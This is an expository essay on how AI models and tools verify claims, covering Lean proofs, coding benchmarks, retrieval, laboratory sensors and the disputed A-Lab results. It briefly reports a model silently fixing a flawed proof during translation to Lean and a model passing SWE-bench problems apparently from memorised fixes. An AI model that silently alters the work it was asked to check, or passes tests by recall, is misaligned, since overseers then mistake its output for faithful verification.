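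It is not clear that people need their senses to understand what they read. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, describes experiments in which people read that someone hammered a nail into the floor and then saw a picture of a nail. They were faster to confirm that the sentence had mentioned a nail when the pictured nail was vertical, although the sentence didn't give its direction. Readers evidently fill in physical detail, but this could be a by-product of understanding a sentence rather than something understanding requires. In other experiments, interfering with the parts of the brain that control movement, or keeping people's hands or feet busy, affected how they processed words for actions with those limbs. Trott finds this evidence suggestive but less consistent. If picturing a scene helps, it should help most with accident reports and assembly instructions,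 where a reader may notice a mistake only by working out where everything is.

### Physical reasoning from images and video

Models that take in images and video don't have to rely on descriptions of this kind, but the early ones still did badly. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) cites an older test with questions about whether things were to the left or right, above or below, close or far. People got 90% right, GPT-4V 36% and Qwen-VL-Max 49%.

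More recent models do better on some problems. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested models on questions about simple mechanics using pictures, and scores ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 85%. GPT-5 got 70% on levers and 70% on centres of mass. A different model did best on Newton's first law, and none led in all three areas. The researchers suspect that the models rely partly on familiar patterns. *TriPhysBench* (2026) uses video and requires models to combine what they see with knowledge of physics. The best of six models averaged 0.50 for correct answers.

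Scores like these are hard to interpret unless people answer the same questions. *ViSTR-Bench* (2026) compares models with people on questions about movement in video and reports that models remain far behind. It contrasts this with a test of advanced science questions, on which GPT-5 Pro scored 88.4% and human experts 65%. On physical reasoning from video, however, *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) reports that models are about as accurate as people but use different strategies. A checker that uses different strategies from people may also make different mistakes in unusual cases.

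Tests with matched pairs provide some of the most useful evidence for judging checkers. *PhysMind* (2026) gives results on Physion++, a set of videos in which the viewer must predict whether two objects will touch. In each pair, the objects start the final stage from the same positions, but a hidden mechanical property differs, and so does the outcome. A model gets credit only if it predicts both outcomes correctly, so one that always answers "they will touch" would be correct on half the videos but get no credit.

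GPT-5.5 got about 22.4% of the pairs right, compared with about 22.9% for random guessing. PhysMind, a system that turns a video into a simulation it can run, got the best result, 27.1%, which is only slightly better than guessing. The video contained evidence about the outcome, in the likelihood-ratio sense, but on this measure GPT-5.5 did no better with it than it would have by guessing. Sutton's robot had the same problem, since it mislabelled doorways despite having cameras.

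A good explanation is not a reliable sign that a model has judged a video correctly. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) tested how well models judge physical events in videos and also graded their reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave better explanations than the standard open models, yet both scored below a third on the judgments. Extra training raised the scores of two of the open models by 28 and 33 percentage points, to 42% and 46%. Training can therefore reduce these weaknesses, and newer models may already have lost some of them, so anyone choosing a checker needs results for the model they plan to use.

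### What else reaches a current model

Models can now take in more than text, both in training and when someone asks them to check something. Software usually cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers like those the network uses for tokens. Systems that accept sound do something similar with short stretches of a recording. According to Xu and colleagues, the training data for the Gemini model they tested included photographs, charts, screenshots and video.

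Many systems can also run programs. The model outputs a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input. The result is often text, but if the command reads a temperature sensor, that text is evidence just as the freezer log is.

Training on outcomes, which Reynolds described for proofs and running code, can also use physical results. Physical results are harder to supply in large numbers, so researchers often simulate them. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) starts from the idea that people learn how objects behave by handling them, and presents a first attempt to teach a model the same way with simulated stacks of coloured blocks. A simulator applies equations that people wrote, so a model trained in one may also learn any errors in those equations.

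None of this training replaces current information. A model that has learned how stacks of boxes usually fall still needs a photograph, a sensor reading or a report to check whether a particular stack fell this morning.

### Whether second-hand access counts

A defender of the words-only argument can reply that all of this is second-hand, since other people's cameras and programs have processed everything before it reaches the model. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* makes this objection, holding that people, but not models, have a direct link to the world through experience. For instance, someone unsure whether the snow outside is white or grey can look and rule out one possibility.

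But a photograph of the snow can rule out the same possibility if the camera records colour accurately. People also depend on this sort of evidence. Physicists at LIGO can't feel gravitational waves and know about them from a detector's output, after electronics and software have processed it. Doctors reading an X-ray don't see the broken bone directly. If processing by an instrument disqualified evidence, it would disqualify theirs too. The analysis itself recommends tools and verification to make models' answers more reliable, although it denies that they give a model any understanding.

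People usually have more control over their instruments than models do. A doctor who can't make out a fracture on an X-ray can ask for another angle or examine the patient's arm. A model works with whatever picture someone sends it, unless the system around it lets it request another. This matters most when the sender has a stake in the result. A landlord who wants a flat to pass inspection can photograph only the walls without mould. A human inspector who worked only from the landlord's photographs would miss the mould too, so the remedy is to have someone else choose what to photograph.

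Control over the camera doesn't help if the verdict ignores what is in the picture, as the matched videos show. A company can test for this on the job it has in mind before it relies on a model. To find out whether a model can check a pressure gauge, for example, an engineer could photograph the gauge at safe and unsafe readings, keep everything else the same, and count how often the verdict changes with the needle.

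## Checking claims that texts, proofs or programs can settle

Checking jobs often involve several kinds of claims, so it helps to sort the claims by what would settle them before asking whether a model can do the job. An engineer, for example, needs photographs of a pressure gauge only to check claims about the pressure.

In an invented example, a laboratory writes a short report on a new type of solar cell. A table in the report lists the efficiency of six cells, which is the share of the incoming light's power that each cell turns into electrical power. The efficiencies are 20.1, 19.8, 21.3, 20.6, 19.9 and 20.7%. The head of the laboratory wants someone to check five claims before the report goes out.

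| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The summary ("four of the six cells exceeded 20%") matches the table | Reading the two side by side |
| The average of the six numbers is 20.4 | Arithmetic |
| The analysis program calculates efficiency in the way the report describes | Examining and running the program |
| Published cells of this type have a median efficiency of 19.5% | Other laboratories' published measurements |
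| The cell on the bench reaches 21.3% | A measurement of that cell |

Nobody has to look at a solar cell to check the summary, the average or the program, so the words-only argument doesn't rule these checks out. The median and the 21.3% depend on measurements of real cells, so rereading the report can't settle them.

Small changes in wording can move a claim from one row to another. "The average of the six numbers is 20.4" is arithmetic, but "our cells average 20.4%" also implies that the laboratory measured all six correctly. A checker that has only the report can confirm the arithmetic but not the measurements.

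Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that models have verified, such as "Factual claims are accurate". For the solar cell report, a tick in that box would hide the difference between the average and the cell on the bench. Cunningham also separates questions by how much effort they take to answer. Software can check with little effort whether code passes a specific test or whether a formalised proof is sound. It takes a lot of effort to find out whether code does everything its specification requires or whether a proof written in ordinary language is sound, which is usually what people want to know.

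### Comparing one text with another

To check the summary, a person or a model splits it into statements, finds the part of the table that each statement is about, and compares the two. Four of the six numbers are above 20, so the statement about 20% passes. Cunningham suggests similar checks for other documents, such as whether a tax return satisfies each of the tax authority's rules or whether an insurance decision is consistent with close precedents.

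A checker typically fails by confirming what the summary includes and missing what it leaves out. Suppose a footnote to the table mentions a seventh cell that short-circuited, and the summary omits it. The summary agrees with every number in the table, but readers will assume that the laboratory made only six cells. A checker that only looks up each statement in the summary may never reach the footnote. It also has to go through the table and its notes and ask whether the summary should have mentioned each item. It is therefore safer to tell a model "List everything in the table and notes that the summary omits" than to ask it "Does the summary match the table?"

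### How a proof assistant accepts a step

The six numbers add up to 122.4, and a sixth of that is 20.4, so the average is right. A model can make mistakes when it predicts the digits, so a system that can run a calculator should use one. The calculator will do the arithmetic correctly, but the average will still be wrong if somebody types 20.1 as 21.0.

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps, each of which has to follow from what came before. A proof assistant is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. AI companies now often use one called Lean.

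*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example of a flawed written proof, which tries to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relies on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factorised version is −1. The claim is still true, since the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)².

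To prove the claim in Lean, an author types it as a formal statement and then gives commands that prove it step by step. At every point Lean keeps track of what the author may use (at the start, only that x is at least −1) and what remains to be proved. One possible proof goes like this:

1. The author states the factorisation and calls a routine that multiplies out both sides. With the flawed version, the right-hand side becomes x³ + x² − x − 1, which doesn't match, and Lean reports an error at that line. With the correct version, the two sides match.
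2. The author derives x + 1 ≥ 0 from the assumption that x is at least −1.
3. For (x − 1)² ≥ 0, the author cites a theorem in Lean's library that squares of real numbers are never negative.
4. The author cites another library theorem, that the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. To use it, the author must supply a proof for each factor, and Lean checks that steps 2 and 3 are exactly the proofs required.

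The routines behind such commands are complicated and may contain mistakes, so Lean checks their output. Each routine has to produce a complete piece of proof in a very basic formal language. A small program called the kernel then applies a fixed set of rules to that piece and rejects it if any part doesn't follow.

Lean's verdict doesn't depend on trusting the author. A referee who can't follow every line of a long proof may give a respected mathematician the benefit of the doubt, but the kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a fraud or a language model wrote the proof. Anyone who doubts the result can run the check again. Reservoir's *unsorry* describes a project in which AI agents pick unproved statements, write proofs and add them to a shared library if the kernel accepts them.

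The project's name refers to a gap that readers should look for. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will give a warning but treat the step as proved. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom can make anything provable. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, including any use of "sorry". When OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, the files came with a "sorry" count of zero, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

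If a proof has no such gaps, Lean's acceptance is very strong evidence that the formal statement is true. A rejection is much weaker evidence against the statement, because Lean also rejects proofs that skip a step any mathematician could fill in.

Lean, not the language model, is arguably doing the checking here, which is an advantage for someone who needs a reliable verdict. Lean needs no senses to check a proof, just as Deep Blue needed none to test its moves.

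### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Lean will accept a proof that (20 + 21) / 2 = 20. Unless the author specifies otherwise, Lean treats these as whole numbers and drops the remainder when dividing them. The statement is true under that definition, but it isn't what the head of the laboratory means by an average. Lean can't detect the mismatch because the intended meaning isn't part of the formal statement. Someone who knows how Lean defines its symbols has to read the statement.

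A similar problem arises when a model translates a written proof into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the flawed factorisation and asked it to write that argument as a Lean proof. The model returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. This helps someone who wants to know whether the claim is true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a verdict on the written proof would wrongly conclude that it was correct. If the model silently repairs mistakes, Lean may accept the translation whether or not the original was correct, so the likelihood ratio of that acceptance for the claim "the written proof is correct" could be close to 1.

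The same question came up over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, with a paper and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives, using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its calculation is slightly different. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

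Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it should matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma, because Lean has not checked that version of it.

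The researchers also asked a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for mistranslations in this lemma. In less than four minutes, it found the extra derivative and cited the relevant passages in the paper and the code. The task was to compare one text with another, and the model did it well on material that few people can read. But the researchers had named the lemma in the prompt and said they suspected a problem. One success under those conditions doesn't show how often the model would wrongly flag a faithful translation.

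Bastounis and colleagues also argue, more generally, that translating mathematical prose faithfully is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it for all programs. This limit applies to any method that must work for every possible text. It does not determine how often translations go wrong in practice, and a particular mismatch can still be easy to find.

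### The 722 manuscripts

Without a proof assistant, expert readers have to check whether a new proof is correct. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians posed ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that, in the organisers' trials, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but expert reviewers found only two of them correct.

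OpenAI's next large release was far too big for that kind of review. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

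The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems including faulty proofs and incorrect statements, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

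*New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. This is expected, because a wrong sign in a formal proof normally makes a step fail, as it did in the factorisation. But it is weak evidence that the formalised results are sounder, because all three withdrawals trace back to one mistake. OpenAI may also have found it easier to formalise results whose written proofs were already clear. A more informative test would be to pick some of the unformalised manuscripts at random, translate them into Lean step by step without repairing anything, and count how many contain errors.

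Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. Infobae reports that he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the results with no Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

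People and models have to judge the rest from the writing, which is a poor guide to whether a result is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found one manuscript so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. The mathematician also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about at least one of the high-profile results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". Neither reaction shows that a result is false. An editor who rejects unreadable papers saves time and usually loses little, but the model that produced the manuscript may write badly even when its mathematics is right, and Lean will accept an ugly proof if every step follows.

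### Running a program

The solar laboratory's analysis program takes pairs of voltage and current readings. It should multiply each pair to get the power, find the highest power, and divide it by the power of the light falling on the cell. To test it, someone can feed it readings with a known answer. Suppose the light delivers 100 milliwatts:

| Voltage (volts) | Current (milliamps) | Power (milliwatts) |
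|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | 19.2 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 20.7 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 18.0 |

The right answer is 20.7%. A faulty program that multiplies the highest voltage by the highest current would give 24%, so this test would expose the fault. The test makes contact with the facts even though the readings are invented and no solar cell is involved, because the claim is about the program and the program's behaviour determines the result.

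A different test could miss the fault. If the current in the made-up readings stayed at 20 milliamps up to 1 volt, the correct program and the faulty one would both give 20%. Passing a test shows only that the program gave the right answer on that input, so someone has to choose inputs on which likely mistakes would change the answer.

Tests can also reject good programs. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that companies have used to measure how well models write code. Each problem comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the issue's description and the project's code, edits the code, and passes if the edited code passes tests that the model hasn't seen. Some tests check that the change solves the problem, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

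OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI says the flawed tests reject working solutions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem was to write a tool that reads a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests tried to import a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical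 function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

The audit covered problems that o3 had trouble with, which are likely to have more bad tests than usual, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, about 82 problems were flawed, which is at least 16% of the 500. Before releasing the set in 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 problems for this sort of flaw, with three people reviewing each problem independently, but these flawed problems still got through. Judging a test's fairness by reading it is also a text check, and skilled people made many mistakes at it.

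Tests that reject good work mainly weaken the evidence from a failure. Suppose a set of tests passes 98 of 100 correct programs and 5 of 100 faulty ones. A faulty program is then about 48 times as likely to fail as a correct one (95 ÷ 2). If the tests are too narrow and pass only 60 of the correct programs, that ratio falls to about 2.4 (95 ÷ 40). The evidence from a pass weakens much less, because a correct program is still 12 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (60 ÷ 5), down from about 20 times (98 ÷ 5).

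Passes on SWE-bench Verified had a separate problem, because the issues and their fixes are public. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some of them, which suggests that the material was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced it. The code may well have worked, but the pass was weak evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the set, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

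### Sutton on generating and evaluating

Proof checkers and test runs are central to what Richard Sutton now says about language models. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his 2026 argument that scientific discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He says a purely generative model produces variations but can't identify the good ones on its own. The argument recalls his verification principle of 2001.

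The evaluation can come from people, for instance when they choose the best of several generated images, or from a checkmate, a valid formal proof, a successful program run or a high reward in a simulation. Sutton therefore counts several AI systems as capable of real discovery, including AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check; and Claude Code, which writes programs and can run them.

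This gives the words-only argument little support. AlphaProof has no more contact with the physical world than a chatbot does. For Sutton, the difference is that something other than the generator's own estimate of what is likely determines whether AlphaProof's output succeeds.

GPT-4o mini labelled news outlets better than chance without any tools, so Sutton goes too far if he means that a purely generative model's verdicts contain no information. thezvi argues that the model behind the 722 manuscripts must be fairly good at verifying its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake in the manuscripts and have found few. This is some evidence, but the number of known mistakes also depends on how many of the manuscripts anyone has read closely.

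Sutton's case is stronger for new results, because a model's good record on familiar claims may not carry over to them. Lean applies the same rules to a new theorem as to an old one, so its reliability doesn't depend on whether anyone has seen the theorem before.

According to The Decoder, it is unclear how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests. In the solar laboratory, a model with a good set of tests could rewrite the analysis program a thousand times and keep the fastest version that passes, but those runs would not show whether the cell on the bench reaches 21.3% efficiency.

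## Checking claims that only a measurement can settle

To find out whether the solar cell on the bench reaches 21.3% efficiency, someone has to put it under a lamp of known strength and measure the voltage and current it produces. A language model can't do this by itself, but people can connect it to measurements. They can let it search documents that report other people's measurements, let it query a database, send it sensor readings or camera images, or let it operate the laboratory equipment.

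Each of these lets the facts affect the verdict through several steps that can fail. Anyone who relies on the verdict needs to know who vouches for each step and how a failure would be discovered.

### Searching documents

Retrieval is the most indirect route. Software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Suppose the claim is that a river flooded a certain town in 1953. A resident saw the water, a reporter wrote down the resident's account, a newspaper printed it, and a search engine found the page. The reporter and the newspaper vouch for the passage, but the search engine's owner vouches for very little, since the engine only finds pages that seem relevant to the query.

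If the reporter made the story up, the passage will read the same as a true one, so the model can't tell from that page. The model may discover the fabrication if it finds an independent account, such as the river authority's record of water levels.

SAFE, a system from 2024, was an early attempt to check long answers this way. It splits an answer into single factual statements, runs five web searches on each, and has a language model decide whether the results support the statement. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compares it with a newer system, BAFE, which runs only one search per statement. Three people with full internet access judged each statement independently, and their majority vote counted as correct. BAFE agreed with the majority on 89.3% of statements and SAFE on 84.5%. SAFE also took almost 29 minutes and cost about 49 cents per answer.

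Many of SAFE's searches returned duplicates, and the researchers suspect that the extra results sometimes distracted the model. The human raters didn't always agree with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

These figures measure how well each system reproduces the verdicts of human raters using a search engine. Because the raters also depended on the web, the figures don't measure how often those verdicts are true. If every page about the flood repeats the same invented story, the raters and the software will agree on a wrong verdict.

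### Querying a database

To check the claim that published solar cells of a certain type have a median efficiency of 19.5%, a model needs every relevant measurement, and a search that returns a few pages can't supply them. The model can instead write a query, which database software runs to retrieve the matching records, and then use a calculator to find the median. It relies on the laboratories for accurate measurements and on the people who run the database to copy them correctly.

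A wrong record may stand out, as when someone has entered 0.195 instead of 19.5, but missing records are harder to notice. If laboratories publish only their best cells, every record can be accurate and the median will still be higher than the median for all the cells they make. A person can check the copying by tracing twenty random records back to the original publications, but this won't reveal the cells nobody published.

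Some databases also mix measurements with predictions. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database records about 200,000 known crystals. The Materials Project, another database, combines known crystals with ones that exist only as calculations. In 2023 Google DeepMind added a collection of up to 2.2 million more predictions. A checker that finds an entry for a compound therefore needs to see whether anyone has made it. A missing entry is only weak evidence that the compound is new, because no database contains everything chemists have made.

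### Reading sensors and cameras

A model that uses a live sensor relies on the people who calibrated the instrument, connected it and wrote the software that passes on its readings, rather than on authors and publishers. The model may receive only "21.3%" and a time.

Suppose the cable comes loose and the software keeps sending the last value it received, which still looks normal. A technician can expose the fault by covering the cell, which should reduce its output to almost nothing. The technician could detect a different fault, a lamp that has dimmed with age, by measuring a reference cell whose efficiency another laboratory has established. In both tests, the technician deliberately sets what is being measured and then checks what reading reaches the model.

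The reading could also belong to the wrong cell, and a camera pointed at the label would help catch that mistake. Researchers at the University of Liverpool have built LIRA, an open-source module that adds inspection to laboratory robots' work. Chemspeed, which supplies equipment for automated laboratories, describes LIRA as a step towards making such laboratories more resilient, but a count of the mistakes LIRA catches would be better evidence than a supplier's description.

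### Directing the equipment

A system that controls the equipment can choose what to measure next. If a cell gives a surprisingly high reading, the system can measure the reference cell to check whether the lamp is too bright. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes software from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. The software still needs an expert to oversee it.

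In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let language models run a laboratory that grows thin films of lithium cobalt oxide. Their system, SynAgent, keeps a written account of how the process works and revises it after each experiment. It tries conditions that should fail according to this account as well as conditions that should work. In 18 experiments it produced highly crystalline films and found that the best ones grow in a narrow range of 650 to 690 °C.

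Testing the predicted failures is important. If a system expects good films only in that range and never tries 750 °C, all its results could match its expectation even if films grew equally well at 750 °C. A system with full control of a laboratory can easily collect results that would have looked the same whether it was right or wrong. Chemists accused the best-known automated laboratory of doing almost this.

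### What A-Lab made

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. Its first results appeared in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, Nature, 2023), which reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 attempted. If this was right, such a laboratory could add hundreds of new materials a year.

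The targets came from the Materials Project, whose calculations predicted that they would be stable or very nearly so. Software trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If the target made up more than half of the product, the attempt counted as a success. Otherwise another program used the result to propose a better recipe.

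The X-ray machine sends a beam at the powder and records how strong the scattered rays are at each angle. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal reinforce the rays at certain angles, so a graph of the readings has peaks. The positions and heights of the peaks depend on which elements the crystal contains and how their atoms are arranged. The graph for a mixture shows the peaks of every crystal in it.

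The version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that Nature now carries explains how two programs, neither of them a language model, read these graphs. The first was a neural network, which the team trained for each target on a simulated graph of the target and simulated graphs of known crystals that contained the same elements. The network ran in 100 slightly different versions, and the program used the answer that most of them gave. The second program then applied Rietveld refinement, a standard method that calculates the graph a proposed set of crystals would produce and adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated graph fits the measured one as closely as possible.

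A good fit shows that the proposed crystals could have produced the graph. It doesn't show that other crystals couldn't have.

### Why chemists disputed the X-ray readings

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that none of them was a new material. They praised the robotics but criticized the last step, in which software decided what the powders were.

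They found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes, a count that includes two that people had helped to make:

| Fault | Products affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated graph fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were arranged as predicted, and a known compound with a looser arrangement existed | 24 |
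| The compound was already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common fault concerns how metals are arranged in a crystal. In an ordered crystal, two metals occupy fixed positions in a repeating pattern, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered versions, because its calculations can't place a fraction of an atom at a position. Many of A-Lab's targets were therefore ordered versions of disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

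One target was an ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel, Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted arrangement should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured graph has no peak there. Leeman and colleagues think the powder was an ordinary blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The spacing of the atoms supports this. The spacing is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and a blend falls in between in proportion to its ingredients. The powder's spacing was 4.203, about 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide. A blend with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should be at 25%.

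The X-ray machine worked, and its graph contained the evidence against the prediction. In another case, the graph contained hardly any evidence either way. The target was a compound of lead, tin and antimony with the tin and antimony in fixed positions. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has only one electron fewer than an antimony atom, so swapping them barely changes the graph. The calculated graphs for the ordered target and a disordered compound known since the 1980s are almost identical. A good fit is therefore about equally likely for either compound, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. The strength of the evidence depends on which alternative you want to rule out. The same fit is strong evidence that the ingredients reacted, since the unreacted powders would have given different peaks.

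Leeman and colleagues call A-Lab's approach a "positive testing strategy", which looks only for evidence for a hypothesis. A chemist who thinks a powder is new should first try to explain its graph with known compounds, including unreacted ingredients and mixtures. Chemists also normally measure which elements a sample contains. This works badly when only half the powder is the target compound, because the measurement averages over everything in the sample.

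The critics had no access to the original data and reconstructed the graphs from published images. This weakens their analysis, so they don't claim that their alternative fits are conclusive. But critics only have to show that a known explanation fits about as well, because someone who claims a discovery has to rule out the known explanations.

### How the matter stands

Nature published a correction in January 2026, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* by Dairaghi (2026). In the correction, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*) said that by "novel" they had meant new to the platform and "not necessarily new to science". They had also repeated the X-ray analysis by hand, and reviewers had examined the new analysis.

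| | 2023 article | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Counted as made | 41 | 36 |
| X-ray data inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |

The team dropped one target because its structure had been in the software's training data by mistake. For the four inconclusive ones, known compounds could explain the graphs too. (The 36 in this table aren't the same 36 products that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

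The repeat analysis came closer to what the critics had asked for. The team checked whether any known compound could account for the peaks and, where one could, compared its fit with the target's. They report that in each of the 36 cases they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. But in the corrected article they also count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the magnesium–nickel powder can count as a success for A-Lab even if it is a blend that chemists already knew.

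The critics were right about novelty, and the team has given up that claim. The two sides have partly been answering different questions about whether A-Lab made what it set out to make. Both also worked from the same X-ray graphs. Where ordered and disordered crystals give nearly the same graph, nobody can tell which one A-Lab made by analysing the graph again. Someone would have to measure the powder in another way.

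The case could also mislead an AI checker that relies on retrieval. In PubMed Central, a public archive, the corrected article's abstract gives 36 compounds from 57 targets, but a one-sentence summary just below it still gives "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets". Older news stories, such as Chemistry World's report on the critique, also give 41 as the number the team claimed. A checker asked whether A-Lab made 41 new compounds could find a dozen pages with that number, all tracing back to one article that its authors have corrected.

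### Listing the rival explanations

Some of the same researchers have since built software that looks for alternatives, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). The program starts with the known crystals that contain the right elements, tries combinations of up to five, and keeps every one that fits the X-ray graph well. It groups crystals whose graphs are nearly the same. If several explanations fit, it reports all of them and leaves the choice to an expert or a further measurement.

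A-Lab's software gave a single answer in cases where Dara would show a person that there was a choice to make. Dara can still miss an explanation because it considers only the crystals on its starting list, which excludes those that calculations predict to be very unstable. These predictions can be wrong. A-Lab kept producing a well-known compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen that the calculations had marked as highly unstable.

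Language models now do this kind of analysis too. In *Verifiable pXRD* (2026), agents built on language models tried to work out crystal structures from X-ray graphs, and practised on simulated graphs whose structures the researchers knew. Given repeated attempts at a set of 20 problems, the agents found the exact structure for 18. For each problem, the researchers then chose the attempt whose calculated graph best fitted the one the agents had been given, and this selected the right structure in all 18 cases.

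The fit worked well as a test there because the wrong candidates evidently gave worse graphs. It would not have separated the ordered and disordered tin compounds, and the researchers say that a close match must come with a correct identification of the crystals. A trial of such an agent as a checker could include pairs like this, to see whether the agent answers that the two can't be distinguished from the graph. *AutoXRD* (2026), an evaluation of agents on X-ray analysis, partly addresses this by requiring reports to state their uncertainty and recommend next steps.

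### Checking household plans from text alone

A-Lab had furnaces, robots and an X-ray machine, but its test was still inadequate. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, in which language models checked physical tasks with no access to the scene.

The researchers used 100 records of people steering a simulated robot through household tasks such as making a sandwich, with 1,408 actions in total. The people had made mistakes, including picking up a remote control while cooking and switching off a microwave that wasn't on. Each model received the goal and the list of actions as text only, and had to flag unnecessary, contradictory or missing actions. The researchers then compared these flags with human labels.

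| Checker | Share of mistakes flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| A set of fixed rules | 22% | 71% |

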